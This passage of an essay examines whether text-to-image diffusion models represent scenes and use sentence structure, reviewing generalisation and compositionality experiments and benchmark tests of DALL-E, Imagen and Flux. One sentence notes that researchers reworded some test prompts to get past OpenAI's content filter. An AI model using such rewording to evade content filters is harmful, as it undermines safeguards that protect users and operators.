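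Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence of generalisation in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They trained two networks on sets of face photographs with no images in common, then had both generate images from the same starting noise. With 1 to 100 training images, each network reproduced faces from its own set. With 1,000, the outputs resembled particular training images but had distortions. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, which was in neither set.

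Neither network could have copied that face. What they learned depended on what the two training sets had in common and on the design of the networks, and hardly at all on individual photographs. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as independence from the particular training sample, so two networks could generalise in this sense and agree with each other, yet both be wrong about faces in general.

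They also examined what the networks were doing. For a noisy image $y$, a network of the kind they analysed computes

$$f(y)=\sum_k \lambda_k(y)\,\langle y,e_k(y)\rangle\,e_k(y)$$

Here the $e_k(y)$ are patterns, $\langle y,e_k(y)\rangle$ is the amount of each pattern in the noisy image, and $\lambda_k(y)$ determines how much of it is kept. Patterns with $\lambda_k$ near 1 survive and those with $\lambda_k$ near 0 disappear. The patterns were waves that follow contours and fill smooth regions. The networks tended to use such patterns even on artificial images where other patterns would have worked better.

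This description mentions edges and smooth areas but no noses or eyes. The networks may still have represented faces, because the patterns change from image to image and something in the network has to select them. But the claim that a network generalises is separate from the claim that it represents objects. The networks also took no prompts, so the experiment doesn't test new combinations of words.

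### Unseen combinations in miniature

Nobody can be sure which combinations a training set taken from the web contains. Okawa and colleagues avoided this problem by making their own images of circles and triangles, which were red or blue and large or small. They trained a diffusion model on four of the eight combinations and prompted it to generate the other four. Each prompt was three binary digits, one each for shape, color and size, instead of a sentence, so a poor text encoder couldn't affect the result.

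The model learned to draw all the missing combinations, but at different times. By the fourth pass through the training data, it could draw rough shapes and sizes. It kept drawing almost everything in red, the more common colour, until about the tenth pass. Around the twentieth, it could use blue correctly in combinations that differed from some training combination in one property. Around the fortieth, it could draw the small blue triangle, which differed from every training combination in at least two properties.

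Okawa and colleagues explain the sudden success at the end with a simple model. Suppose a combination needs $n$ separate abilities, and training has a probability $p$ of producing each one at every step. The probability that all of them are present after $t$ steps is

$$P(n)=\big(1-(1-p)^t\big)^n$$

If three independent abilities each have a 50% chance of being present, there is a 12.5% chance that all three are. At 90% each, that chance is 73%, so steady progress on each ability looks like a sudden jump in all three together.

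The model failed when it was trained on a different set of four combinations. In training, the second digit was 1 only for small blue triangles, and the model treated it as a signal for a small triangle, even where the other digits specified a circle. Further training on one of the missing combinations didn't fix this. All three properties varied in the training data, and a model that separated them would have fitted the data perfectly, but the model learned a shortcut that also fitted it.

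Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, followed the learning process more closely. They trained a model on large red, large blue and small red circles, then tested it on small blue ones. Early in training, the model drew something close to one of the three kinds it had seen. After about 8,000 training steps, some runs produced small blue circles with nearly perfect accuracy, while others still failed. But when the researchers strengthened the colour signal, or added a "blue" component to the vector that carried the request, every run succeeded from about 6,000 steps, which showed that the model could produce the image before an ordinary request would get it to.

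So a wrong picture is weak evidence that a model lacks the relevant structure. Park and colleagues trained a model on photographs of faces that included no women with hats. Ordinary prompts never produced a woman with a hat in 2 million steps of training, but changing the model's internal vectors did.

They also looked at why a leading image generator of the time drew a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one. Captions rarely mention that a strawberry is red. To imitate this, they deleted the word "red" from a growing share of the captions for red triangles. As the share rose, the model's output for "blue triangle" went from blue through purple to red. The model had learned red as part of the meaning of "triangle", because the captions did not separate the colour from the shape.

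Both studies support the idea that diffusion models can separate the properties of an object and recombine them, but neither tests premise 3. Each image contains one simple object, so no object can hide another, and Park and colleagues say they did not study relations between objects. The models also receive shape and colour as separate numbers, so they don't have to do all the separating themselves. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions directly to large models, just as one would be cautious about generalizing from an experiment on fruit flies.

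### Making the parts agree

In a picture generated from a prompt for a dog standing in front of a bicycle, the parts of the front wheel visible on either side of the dog have to belong to the same circle. The dog has to be the right size for its distance, and its shadow has to fall in the same direction as the bicycle's. These requirements connect parts of the picture that may be hundreds of pixels apart.

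Suppose a picture has five objects, each lit from the left or the right. If the network chose each direction by a separate coin toss, all five would agree in only 1 picture out of 16, so something has to coordinate them. But the coordination could come from a fixed rule, such as always lighting things from above because most photographs look that way, which wouldn't require a variable for the position of the light source. People also overlook many errors in shadows and reflections, so a picture can look consistent with less agreement than premise 3 suggests.

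The best rival to premise 4 begins with the opposite assumption, that distant parts of the picture don't coordinate at all. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from a puzzle about the training loss. The prediction that minimises it is a probability-weighted average, and if the training images are the only candidates, the ideal denoiser computes

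$$\hat{x}(z)=\sum_i w_i(z)\,x_i,\qquad w_i(z)\propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z-\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_i\|^2}{2(1-\alpha_t)}\right)$$

where $z$ is the noisy image, the $x_i$ are the training images, the weights $w_i$ add up to one, and $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to 0 as the noise increases. The closer $z$ is to a training image, the more weight that image gets, and the next step moves $z$ closer still. The process ends at an exact copy. A diffusion model that did its training task perfectly could therefore never draw anything new.

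Kamb and Ganguli propose that two limits keep the network from being perfect in this way. They studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Such a network is local, meaning its prediction for a pixel depends only on a window around that pixel. It is also translation-equivariant, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output in the same way, so the network has no direct information about where a window is in the image.

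The best denoiser under those limits has almost the same formula as before. For each pixel $p$, the sum runs over patches instead of whole images:

$$\hat{x}(z,p)=\sum_q w_q(z,p)\,q_0$$

The sum includes every patch $q$ of the right size from anywhere in any training image. $q_0$ is the patch's central pixel, and the weight $w_q$ depends on how well the patch matches the window around $p$. The same feedback now operates separately in each neighbourhood, so opposite corners of the picture may settle on patches from different training images. Neighbouring patches fit together, but the resulting mosaic can be new as a whole.

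Their smallest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and 3-by-3-pixel windows. The ideal denoiser could produce only those two images, but the local one can produce any picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide satisfy this rule, and a 32-pixel-wide grid whose edges wrap around allows more than 4.8 million patterns of such stripes alone.

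### How far the mosaic theory reaches

Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula's images with those of trained networks one by one, starting both from the same noise. They measured the agreement with $r^2$, which equals 1 for a perfect match. On four sets of small images (handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and faces), the median values range from 0.89 to 0.96 in the detailed results, while the abstract reports 0.94 to 0.96 for the best network on each set. However, they had to measure the size of the window, which shrinks as denoising proceeds, from the trained networks.

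This is a serious problem for "the only way" in premise 4. The formula has no variable for an object, its depth or the direction of the light, but it produces nearly the same new pictures as a trained network. It describes only which output follows from which input, so the network could still represent something more between the two, but it wouldn't need to.

The same theory explains a failure that supports premise 3. Networks trained on clothing sometimes draw trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves, and the formula predicts these mistakes in the same pictures. Late in denoising, the window is less than about five pixels wide, so whether one spot becomes part of a leg can't depend on how many legs there are elsewhere. The mosaic therefore avoids scene structure but lacks the global agreement that, according to premise 3, a fitting picture needs.

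*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), a philosophical paper on machine learning, draws the stronger conclusion that the error in the trousers is a sign of "worldlessness", arguing that the model has no world in which trousers are for wearing. A simpler explanation for the error is that the model's window is too small. A network with a larger window might get the number of legs right and still not understand what trousers are for.

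Self-attention layers let most text-to-image models of the Stable Diffusion type use information from outside the small window. Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with an existing network that had these layers, using 100 of its pictures of everyday objects. The median agreement between the formula and the network fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser that only copies. In the largest group of cases, the network seemed to turn the formula's blurry mosaic into a recognisable object, often by separating a foreground from a background. Kamb and Ganguli don't have a theory of how attention does this.

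An $r^2$ of 0.77 can't establish the conclusion in *The Metaphysics We Train* that attention doesn't replace the mixing of patches. Two pictures may share colours and general layout, and so agree quite well pixel by pixel, while only one contains a recognisable horse. The theory may therefore fail to predict the part of the picture that matters for premise 4.

Attention may also carry less information between distant parts of an image than its design allows. *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion still makes coherent, high-quality pictures when each cell can attend only to a window of 13 by 13 cells, and takes this as evidence that the network relies mostly on local patterns. However, this restriction doesn't cut distant parts of the image off from one another. Stable Diffusion's middle layers work on much coarser grids, where 13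 cells span most or all of the picture, and information can travel further with each layer and each denoising step.

Kamb and Ganguli's theory also leaves out text. Their networks received no prompts, and their formula can't easily accept them. With captions, the ideal denoiser would average only over the training images that have the requested caption, so for a new prompt it would have nothing to average. A theory of how a network follows new prompts has to explain how the network relates them to the captions it was trained on, and locality in the image doesn't explain this.

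*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) tries to fill the gap by extending locality to the request. In a local network, each part of the image depends only on nearby pixels and the relevant part of the request. If the request is a list of locations for simple 3D shapes, the network can draw the shape at one location without using the others. Models that worked this way could draw more objects than their training images had contained. Imposing a local design on a model that had failed at this restored the ability, so the link between locality and the ability is more than a correlation. The evidence from SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, is preliminary.

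A list of locations is an easy case for this approach because it gives each object's exact position, which a prompt like "a dog in front of a bicycle" does not. Before the model can generate each region from only the relevant words, it has to determine which region the dog will occupy and which part of the bicycle it will hide. A local mechanism could then generate the dog, so the two accounts may describe different stages of the same process.

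There is also a dispute about where locality comes from. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that it reflects the images more than the network. Nearby pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so a good denoiser will rely on them whatever its design. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) builds on this finding and changes the correlations in order to change how local a model is. (*Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* does so by masking parts of the data.)

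In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) reply that neither explanation is enough. They trained slightly different versions of one network on the same 1,000 faces. The standard version, with three layers that shrink the image, produced new and fairly realistic faces. A version with four such layers had a wider window and mostly copied its training images. A version with only two produced badly distorted faces. Another version had the standard window size but fewer channels, and its faces were blurry.

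All these networks had the same data, so statistics alone can't explain the differences, and the blurry faces show that window size can't either. Levine and Weiss conclude that a network makes good new pictures only when its built-in tendencies match the kind of image it has to draw. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) adds the training procedure, since the design only fixes which functions a network could compute and training selects one of them. If realistic new images depend on so many details, an argument from limited size alone is unlikely to establish what a network has to represent.

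### The argument from compression

The weaker version of premise 4 rests on economy. A network is a program of limited length that has to account for an enormous variety of pictures. A human programmer would write the rules of perspective and occlusion once, because listing every view of every object would take far more code. Supporters of the argument expect training to find a similarly compact solution. They compare training to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weights every program that could have produced the data by $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits. Short programs dominate because each bit saved doubles a program's weight.

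One can make this more exact by counting the total length of a description:

$$L(\text{model})+L(\text{images}\mid\text{model})$$

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the length of the extra information needed to get the images back. Adding rules of geometry makes the first term longer, but it reduces the total if the second term shrinks by more. With 160 million training images, rules that saved one bit per image would offset 20 megabytes of added program, which is more than enough to hold the rules of perspective.

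The results of Kadkhodaie and colleagues partly fit this picture. A network trained on 100 faces copies them, while one trained on 100,000 learns something more general. But economy favours any regularity that saves more capacity than it uses, and the regularities of contours and patches use little and apply to every image. Representing the scene's geometry is economical only if it saves enough beyond what those regularities already save. That further saving may be large for street scenes and close to nothing for portraits against a plain wall.

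The comparison with Solomonoff induction is also weak in one respect, because training doesn't search through programs in order of length. It adjusts a fixed number of weights in small steps, and it stops rewarding improvements once the prediction error is low. A simpler solution was available for the model that treated one digit as a signal for a small triangle, but training didn't find it. Park and colleagues saw something similar when they deleted colour words, because the remaining captions no longer gave the model a strong enough training signal to separate colour from shape.

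One researcher who defends the compression argument thinks image generators may well build an internal 3D scene from the prompt and then render it, but concedes that there is no very concrete evidence that they do. The researcher reports that many others in the field believe something similar. Their belief is a reason to look for such a scene inside the networks, but it doesn't show that one exists.

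### "Must represent" and "happens to represent"

The argument from prompts is meant to show that a network must represent the scene. Whether Stable Diffusion does is a separate question. The mosaic formula refutes the claim that a network must do so for small pictures of digits and clothing. The claim remains open for large scenes with several interacting objects, because the local theories don't yet reproduce such scenes from a new prompt. For these scenes, premise 4 is a reasonable bet about the most efficient solution, but it doesn't prove that no other solution exists.

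Even a successful proof would show only that the network has to make distant parts of the picture consistent with each other, not whether it does this with a depth map, a list of objects or some encoding that has no simple description.

Researchers can check directly whether a particular trained network happens to represent the scene. Chen and colleagues reported that Stable Diffusion's activations represent depth and the position of the main object, and that altering these representations changes the picture. Such a result doesn't establish premise 4, since another network might draw equally good scenes by other means. A network that drew consistent scenes without representing depth or objects would refute premise 4. To show that a network lacked these representations, researchers would have to rule out that they were present in a form too complicated for their probes to detect.

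## How well generated images match the structure of the sentence

The argument that following a prompt requires representing the scene assumes that text-to-image models produce fitting images for new prompts. Anyone with access to a model can test this, but some prompts test much more than others. For example, when OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2 in April 2022, it showed a picture of an astronaut riding a horse, and critics soon asked for a horse riding an astronaut.

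Both prompts contain the same nouns and the same verb, so a model can tell them apart only by word order. The second is the better test because background knowledge gives the wrong answer. Imagine a model that reads only the list of words. It puts the astronaut on top 95% of the time, because people ride horses and horses don't ride people. A second model follows the sentence and gets either prompt right 90% of the time. For someone who doesn't know which model they are using, a correct picture multiplies the odds that it is the second one by

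$$\frac{0.90}{0.95}\approx 0.95\ \text{ (astronaut on horse)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{0.90}{0.05}=18\ \text{ (horse on astronaut)}$$

The famous picture of an astronaut riding a horse is therefore almost no evidence that DALL-E 2 used the structure of the sentence, however good it looks. A reversed prompt also stops being a useful test once it becomes famous. Pictures of horses riding astronauts have circulated since 2022, and later training sets probably contain some, so each new model has to be tested with new reversed prompts.

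### The first tests of DALL-E 2

In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) gave the system 14 prompts they had designed to be hard and judged ten images for each. Five of the prompts produced at least one image that was right in every respect, but no prompt produced ten such images.

DALL-E 2 made much the same mistakes as a model that worked from a list of words would make. If a prompt named two or three objects, it almost always drew all of them. Any property named in the prompt generally appeared somewhere in the picture, though sometimes on the wrong object. One prompt described a donkey and an octopus holding opposite ends of a rope, the donkey with its mouth, while a cat jumped over the rope. Every image contained a donkey, a cat, a rope and a creature with many legs, but no image got more than one of the relations right.

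Another prompt described a man standing in the shadow of a maple tree on a January afternoon in New England. DALL-E 2 had learned that maples are bare in winter and drew the tree without leaves, though the prompt didn't mention them. But it never put the man in the tree's shadow, which the prompt explicitly described.

The figure of 5 prompts out of 14 depends on taking the best of ten images. If each image is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of ten is right is

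$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

which is already 65% when $p$ is 10%. Marcus and colleagues point out that the right measure depends on the use. An artist can pick the best of ten, while a safety-critical system has to meet a much higher standard. For questions about understanding, the success rate of single images is more informative, especially if one can compare it with the rate for a reversed prompt.

In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) measured how often people judged that generated images matched their prompts. They combined 15 relations, such as "on", "under", "pushing" and "helping", with randomly chosen objects and agents, including a teacup, a robot and an iguana. They made 75 short prompts this way, such as "a box on a knife", and used 18 images for each, or 1,350 in total. 169 people viewed the images in grids and clicked on those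 that matched the prompt.

On average, people judged that an image matched its prompt 22.2% of the time. The rate was 16.9% for physical relations and 28.4% for relations that involve an agent, and no relation reached 50%. These figures may be too high, since people can interpret a picture of one robot touching another as "a robot helping a robot" if the prompt suggests it.

Results varied widely between prompts. People accepted 87% of the images for "a child touching a bowl" but only 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". DALL-E 2 easily drew a spoon in a cup but failed to draw a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman concluded that it succeeded with the spoon in the cup because it had seen many such pictures, not because it understood "in". That comparison is confounded, because the two prompts use different prepositions and a cup doesn't balance well on a spoon. The comparison between the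 child and the monkey is stronger evidence, because touching an iguana is no harder to picture than touching a bowl.

A sentence also determines which meaning of an ambiguous word applies. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (2022) reports that when DALL-E 2 was given the prompt "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium", it drew both the animal and the piece of sports equipment in 11 of 12 images. A person who had read the sentence would have drawn only one of them, normally the animal. The model seems to have used the word "bat" twice, once in each sense.

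### Grammar, and a comparison with children

Leivada, Murphy and Marcus (2022) tested DALL-E 2 on eight kinds of grammatical construction, with five sets of prompts for each and four images per prompt. Averaging their scores gives 5% for passives, 20% for sentences joined by "and", about a third for word order, and about 30% across all eight.

The word-order results are the most useful, because some of them cover a sentence and its reverse. All four images for "the man is watering the plant" were right, and none of those for "the plant is watering the man". Three of four were right for a mother combing a boy, and none for the boy combing his mother. For a third pair, about a man and a dog chasing each other, only one of the eight images was right. The total for the three pairs was 8 out of 24. A model that responds only to which words are present can get at most half of such images right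 on average, so these scores give no sign that word order helped.

Some of the other results are weaker evidence. For "the plate was broken by the woman", Leivada and colleagues counted every image as wrong because none of them showed a woman, but the sentence could still be true if she had left the scene. They also describe DALL-E 2 as performing at or near chance, although it's unclear what chance would mean for an image, which can be wrong in many ways. The result for "the man is drinking water and the woman is drinking orange juice" is more clear-cut, because the man was drinking orange juice in all four images.

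Leivada and colleagues compared these failures with research on when children learn each construction. By the age of three, English-speaking children use word order to work out who did what. *A comparative investigation of compositional syntax and semantics in DALL·E* (Murphy and co-authors, 2025) compares the models with children directly, giving DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 prompts from comprehension tests that several hundred children had completed. An earlier version of the study, which covered only DALL-E 2, reported that the model's images were less accurate than even two-year-olds' answers on every kind of sentence.

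The children had an easier way to show what they knew. A child in a comprehension test usually points to a picture or answers a question, whereas the model has to draw the scene. Few two-year-olds could draw a dog chasing a man, even if they know who is chasing whom. A child choosing between two pictures will also be right half the time by guessing. So the study is good evidence that DALL-E 2's pictures expressed less of the sentence than the children's answers did, but it can't establish that the model had no representation of the sentence.

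### A bet on five prompts

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor that image generators would overcome failures of this kind within three years. They agreed on five scenes:

- a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat
- a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert
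- an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick
- a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

Each prompt also specified a style, such as stained glass or pixel art. Alexander would win if one image out of ten was right in every detail for at least three of the five prompts.

Alexander claimed victory three months later with images from Google's Imagen. Google didn't let Imagen depict people at the time, so the prompts asked for robots instead, and many of his readers objected that this changed the test. Pictures of men in top hats are common, so a model that ignores the sentence will tend to put the hat on the man even when the prompt puts it on the cat. Pictures of robots in top hats are rare, so that mistake is less likely with a robot. The change made this prompt easier, in the same way that an astronaut riding a horse is easier to generate than a horse riding an astronaut. Using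 robots could also make a prompt harder, since robots rarely work on farms, and the robot farmer looked like any other robot.

Other readers pointed out that two of the prompts were ambiguous. Grammatically, either the man or the cat could be wearing the top hat, and either the astronaut or the fox could be wearing the lipstick. A generator can't be wrong about the structure of a sentence if the sentence allows both structures. (Some researchers want to remove the ambiguity before drawing starts. *CCG Diffusion* (2026) uses combinatory categorial grammar, a formal theory of how words combine, for this purpose.)

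The bell was also near the llama's tail instead of on it, and nothing identified the farmer as a farmer. Alexander himself had counted the fox as a failure because none of the foxes wore lipstick. He withdrew his claim. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o drew the original scenes, with people in them, and Vitor conceded.

The terms of the bet were more lenient than they sound. A model that gets each image right only 10% of the time has a 65% chance of producing at least one correct image in ten tries, and so a 77% chance of winning the bet by succeeding on at least three of the five prompts. The prompts also include unusual scenes, such as a cat in a top hat, but none that swap the roles in a familiar scene.

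### DALL-E 3 and reversed roles

OpenAI's DALL-E 3 (2023) normally has a language model rewrite each prompt first. Two groups of researchers suppressed this rewriting as far as they could and repeated the experiments with human judges.

*Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (Fu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used Conwell and Ullman's 75 prompts, with a third of them slightly reworded to get past OpenAI's content filter. DALL-E 3 did better than DALL-E 2 on every relation. For "on", "in" and "near", people accepted more than 80% of DALL-E 3's images and fewer than 40% of DALL-E 2's.

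Then Fu and colleagues took 30 prompts and swapped the two nouns, so that "a tiger chasing a rabbit" became "a rabbit chasing a tiger". Scores fell significantly overall, but the size of the drop depended on the relation. It was large for "on", "in" and "chasing", and close to zero for "near" and "touching". If a cup is near a plate, the plate is also near the cup, so swapping the nouns doesn't change the scene and a list of words is enough. The model lost most where word order mattered most. ("Helping" was an exception. It barely changed, perhaps because people are generous about what counts as helping.)

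Fu and colleagues generated 600 images from 60 more complex prompts, each with two relations, such as "a spoon tied to a box, with the box near a cylinder". Most combinations of relations scored low, but a few scored well, including "in" paired with another "in".

In *Relations, Negations, and Numbers*, Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman (2024) limited their test of relations to physical ones between everyday objects, such as "a potato under a spoon". People accepted 45% of DALL-E 3's images as matching the prompt, compared with 16.9% of DALL-E 2's on similar prompts. "Under" and "tied to" were the hardest relations.

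DALL-E 3 did much worse with negation. When Conwell and colleagues asked for a picture of something that is not a snail, or not a sheep, people accepted only 12.3% of the images, because DALL-E 3 nearly always drew the thing it was told to leave out. It probably did so because captions mostly name what is in a picture, so "sheep" in a caption is strong evidence of a sheep, whatever the other words are. Letting the language model rewrite the prompts raised the rate to 40.7%. The rewriting worked best when it replaced the sheep with something else, but it did this in only about 13% of cases. Usually it added other objects and left the sheep in the prompt.

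Counting failed too, particularly for numbers above three. None of the three abilities, relations, negation or numbers, reliably got above 50% agreement.

### How automatic benchmarks score a picture

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers mostly measure prompt-following with automatic benchmarks. Two of the most widely used are GenEval and T2I-CompBench, both from 2023.

GenEval uses six types of short prompt, which ask for one object, two objects, a specific number of objects, an object of a given colour, two objects in a given position relative to each other, or two objects with a colour each. An object detector finds and outlines the objects in the image. GenEval then counts them, compares the positions of their outlines, and uses CLIP to choose the colour name that best fits each one. An image gets credit only if it passes every check for its prompt. The overall score is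 the average of the success rates for the six types.

T2I-CompBench has longer and more varied prompts and uses different judges for different kinds. For attribute binding, a model that answers questions about images gets a separate question for each phrase, and the score is the product of its probabilities of answering yes:

$$p(\text{yes}\mid\text{image, "a red cube?"})\times p(\text{yes}\mid\text{image, "a blue sphere?"})$$

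If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the image scores 0.72. Asking about each phrase separately keeps an image of a blue cube and a red sphere from scoring well just because all four words match something in it. For spatial relations, T2I-CompBench uses an object detector, as GenEval does. For other relations, such as one person handing something to another, it uses CLIP to measure how similar the image is to the whole prompt.

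CLIP is bad at measuring whether an image matches the structure of a sentence. Marcus and colleagues cite Winoground, a test of how well models match images to captions that use the same words in a different order, on which CLIP did no better than chance. CLIP could therefore give nearly the same score to a tiger chasing a rabbit and a rabbit chasing a tiger. GenEval avoids this problem by leaving out such relations. A high score on either benchmark is good evidence that a model gets colours and positions right, but almost no evidence that it handles reversed roles correctly.

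Even on suitable prompts, automatic judges make many mistakes. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) compared them with people on prompts where at least one of five image generators had succeeded and at least one had failed. One popular method, VQAScore, scores an image by the probability a model gives that it matches the prompt. It agreed with the human verdict 57.7% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Agreement rose to 84% when judging whether colours were attached to the right objects.

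Such errors squeeze all scores towards the middle. If a judge is right with probability $a$, for good and bad images alike, a generator with a true success rate of $r$ gets a measured rate of

$$m = a\,r+(1-a)(1-r)$$

With $a=0.577$, a generator that always fails scores 42% and a perfect one scores 58%. With $a=0.84$, the range is 16% to 84%. (Real judges don't make both kinds of error equally often, and Hayes and colleagues measured agreement on difficult cases, so the distortion in ordinary use is probably smaller.)

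This is a good reason to distrust small differences between benchmark scores, but not to dismiss the failures, because human judges found the same kinds of failure in DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. The errors that Hayes and colleagues describe also tend to raise the generators' scores. An automated judge that has seen the prompt is more likely to say that the image fits it, and automated judges often overlook distorted bodies.

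Their own method doesn't show the prompt to the judge that looks at the image. If the prompt asked for three dogs, the judge is asked how many dogs there are, and a separate language model compares the answer with the prompt. Agreement with people rose to 67.4% on average. It was close to human performance for counting but below 50% for surreal scenes. If a judge's accuracy on a particular kind of prompt is known, one can also correct the score by solving the formula for $r$.

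### What newer models get right

Hayes and colleagues relied on people for their main results. They sorted users' complaints into 27 kinds of failure and wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each by hand. They tested five open models, including Black Forest Labs' Flux and several versions of Stable Diffusion. Flux did best, with 51% of its images correct across all 27 categories. The table shows the categories most directly related to sentence structure.

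| What the prompt required | Flux | Range over the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Colours on the right objects | 93% | 40–97% |
| Shapes on the right objects | 60% | 3–60% |
| Textures on the right objects | 43% | 23–63% |
| Objects in the right positions | 50% | 10–50% |
| Something left out | 25% | 18–46% |
| The opposite of a normal relation | 7% | 0–7% |
| Exact numbers of objects | 0% | 0% |

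Four of the five models put colours on the right objects more than 90% of the time, a task on which DALL-E 2 had done poorly three years earlier. But when the prompt reversed a normal relation, as in the horse riding the astronaut, the best result was 2 correct images out of 30. The models could often put an object in an ordinary position, so the low score probably comes from the conflict with what they had learned is normal.

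The scores of zero for counting exaggerate how badly the models count. A typical prompt asked for exactly two red apples and three yellow bananas on a circular plate, so an image with one extra banana failed. When Hayes and colleagues varied the difficulty, Flux succeeded on 66% of prompts for one object, 10% for two and 3% for three. All the prompts in the study were also meant to cause failures, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary requests fail.

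These figures don't cover the leading systems of late 2026. Flux and the Stable Diffusion models generate images directly from the prompt, while systems like OpenAI's Images 2.0 and Google's Nano Banana Pro reason about the request first, which should help most with counting, negation and unusual roles. GPT-4o's success with Alexander's five scenes in 2025 is one sign of progress beyond the models that Hayes and colleagues tested. The public leaderboards of 2026 don't measure this progress well, because voters may prefer the more attractive of two images even if it shows the wrong number of objects.

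Researchers working on diffusion models still treat the problem as open. *CoBind* (Chen, Caldwell and colleagues, 2026) lists missing objects, attributes on the wrong object and reversed spatial relations as typical failures. It proposes correcting the noisy latent during denoising, first for the layout and later for the attributes. The paper states that the exact improvements "will be added after the experiments are completed", so it does not show how often the failures occur or whether the remedy works.

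### Does success depend on what is common?

The child with the bowl, the monkey with the iguana and the rabbit with the tiger all suggest the objection that an image generator may succeed with a combination only if that combination was common in its training data. DALL-E 3 may do better than DALL-E 2 because it was trained on more combinations.

Conwell and colleagues tested whether more common phrases get better images by looking up their 35 prompts about relations in Google Books. Only 2 appeared, so they split each prompt into halves, such as "a potato under" and "under a spoon", and averaged the frequencies of the halves. Prompts with more frequent halves got better images, with a correlation of 0.43. Fu and colleagues used the language model GPT-3 to estimate how probable each sentence was. The correlation with the success of the images was statistically significant but only 0.09, which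 leaves nearly all of the variation unexplained.

Neither measure is very good. Books contain few descriptions of potatoes under spoons, but photographs of them may not be equally rare. The probability of a sentence also depends on its length and on how common its individual words are. Neither group could look at DALL-E 3's training data. Frequency clearly matters, but we can't tell from these studies how much of the success it explains.

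A more basic reply to the objection is that even a model that distinguishes the two sentences perfectly should be affected by frequency, because captions contain mistakes. Suppose that pictures of tigers chasing rabbits outnumber pictures of rabbits chasing tigers by 10,000 to 1, and that one caption in 1,000 reverses the roles. Of the pictures captioned "a rabbit chasing a tiger", about 10 will then show a tiger chasing a rabbit, and only one will match the caption. Training rewards the model for reproducing this mixture, so a model that learned it perfectly would draw the wrong scene about ten times out of eleven when given that caption.

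With better captions, where only one in 100,000 had the roles reversed, the same model would draw the right scene about 91% of the time. This fits OpenAI's account of DALL-E 3, which attributes much of the model's improvement to more detailed and accurate captions, many of them written by a machine. But we would also expect this improvement if better captions had taught the model to use word order for the first time, so it doesn't show which of the two explanations is right.

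The reply could be used to excuse any failure, but it can be tested. If it is right, a model should draw the rabbit chasing the tiger more often when the prompt asks for that than when it asks for the tiger chasing the rabbit, even if it succeeds only 9% of the time. A model that uses only the list of words would draw it equally often for both prompts. Detecting the difference takes many images for each prompt. With four images per prompt, as in the test of the man and the plant, a model with a 9% success rate would produce no correct image about 69% of the time.

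### What a right or wrong picture is evidence of

One correct picture of an ordinary scene is weak evidence of understanding, and so is one correct picture of an unusual scene if somebody chose it from a large batch. As Marcus and Davis wrote in a later essay about image generators, "Any one trial might be correct, but there is never much of a guarantee." Reliable success with new sentences that reverse who does what is much stronger evidence. It would show that the system uses word order to determine these roles, which is part of what the compositional standard of understanding requires. It would not show how the system does this or whether its words are about anything.

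However, a system can have an ability without using it reliably. People sometimes misread sentences and miscount objects, and nobody concludes from one slip that they can't read or count. Judging a system's ability requires checking whether its errors depend on the sentence in the right way.

A wrong picture has many possible causes. The prompt may have been ambiguous, the judge may have been too strict, or the scene may be hard to draw for anyone. The model may also have the ability but need a stronger signal to use it, as Park and colleagues found with their small blue circles. The most convincing evidence that a model doesn't use sentence structure is a large set of pictures for each of two reversed prompts, with no difference between the sets. Even then, the text encoder may have lost the word order, or the denoising network may have received it and failed to use it.

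## Which part of the system reads the sentence

As with wrong pictures, it is unclear which network is responsible for correct ones. Suppose a generator is given the prompt "a rabbit chasing a tiger" and draws exactly that. The text encoder may have encoded who chases whom, so that the denoising network only had to draw it. Or the text encoder may have supplied little more than a separate meaning for each word, leaving the denoising network to determine which animal does the chasing.

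In 2022 the evidence suggested that the text encoder reads the sentence. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) introduced Google's image generator Imagen, which combined a frozen T5 encoder with a diffusion model that drew pictures 64 pixels wide and two more that enlarged them. Making the text encoder bigger improved picture quality and the match with prompts much more than making the diffusion model bigger.

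It is tempting to conclude that the language ability belongs to the encoder, but the experiment compared gains, and gains are largest where a system is weakest. Suppose a picture follows its prompt only if the encoder preserves the structure of the sentence, with probability $e$, and the denoising network then uses it, with probability $d$. The success rate is

$$P = e\,d$$

If $e$ is 0.4 and $d$ is 0.8, improving the encoder by 0.1 adds 8 percentage points, while improving the denoising network by 0.1 adds 4. Improving the encoder helps more here because it is the worse of the two parts. Imagen's result shows where the bottleneck was in 2022, but not how much each network contributes.

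### What CLIP's text vectors keep

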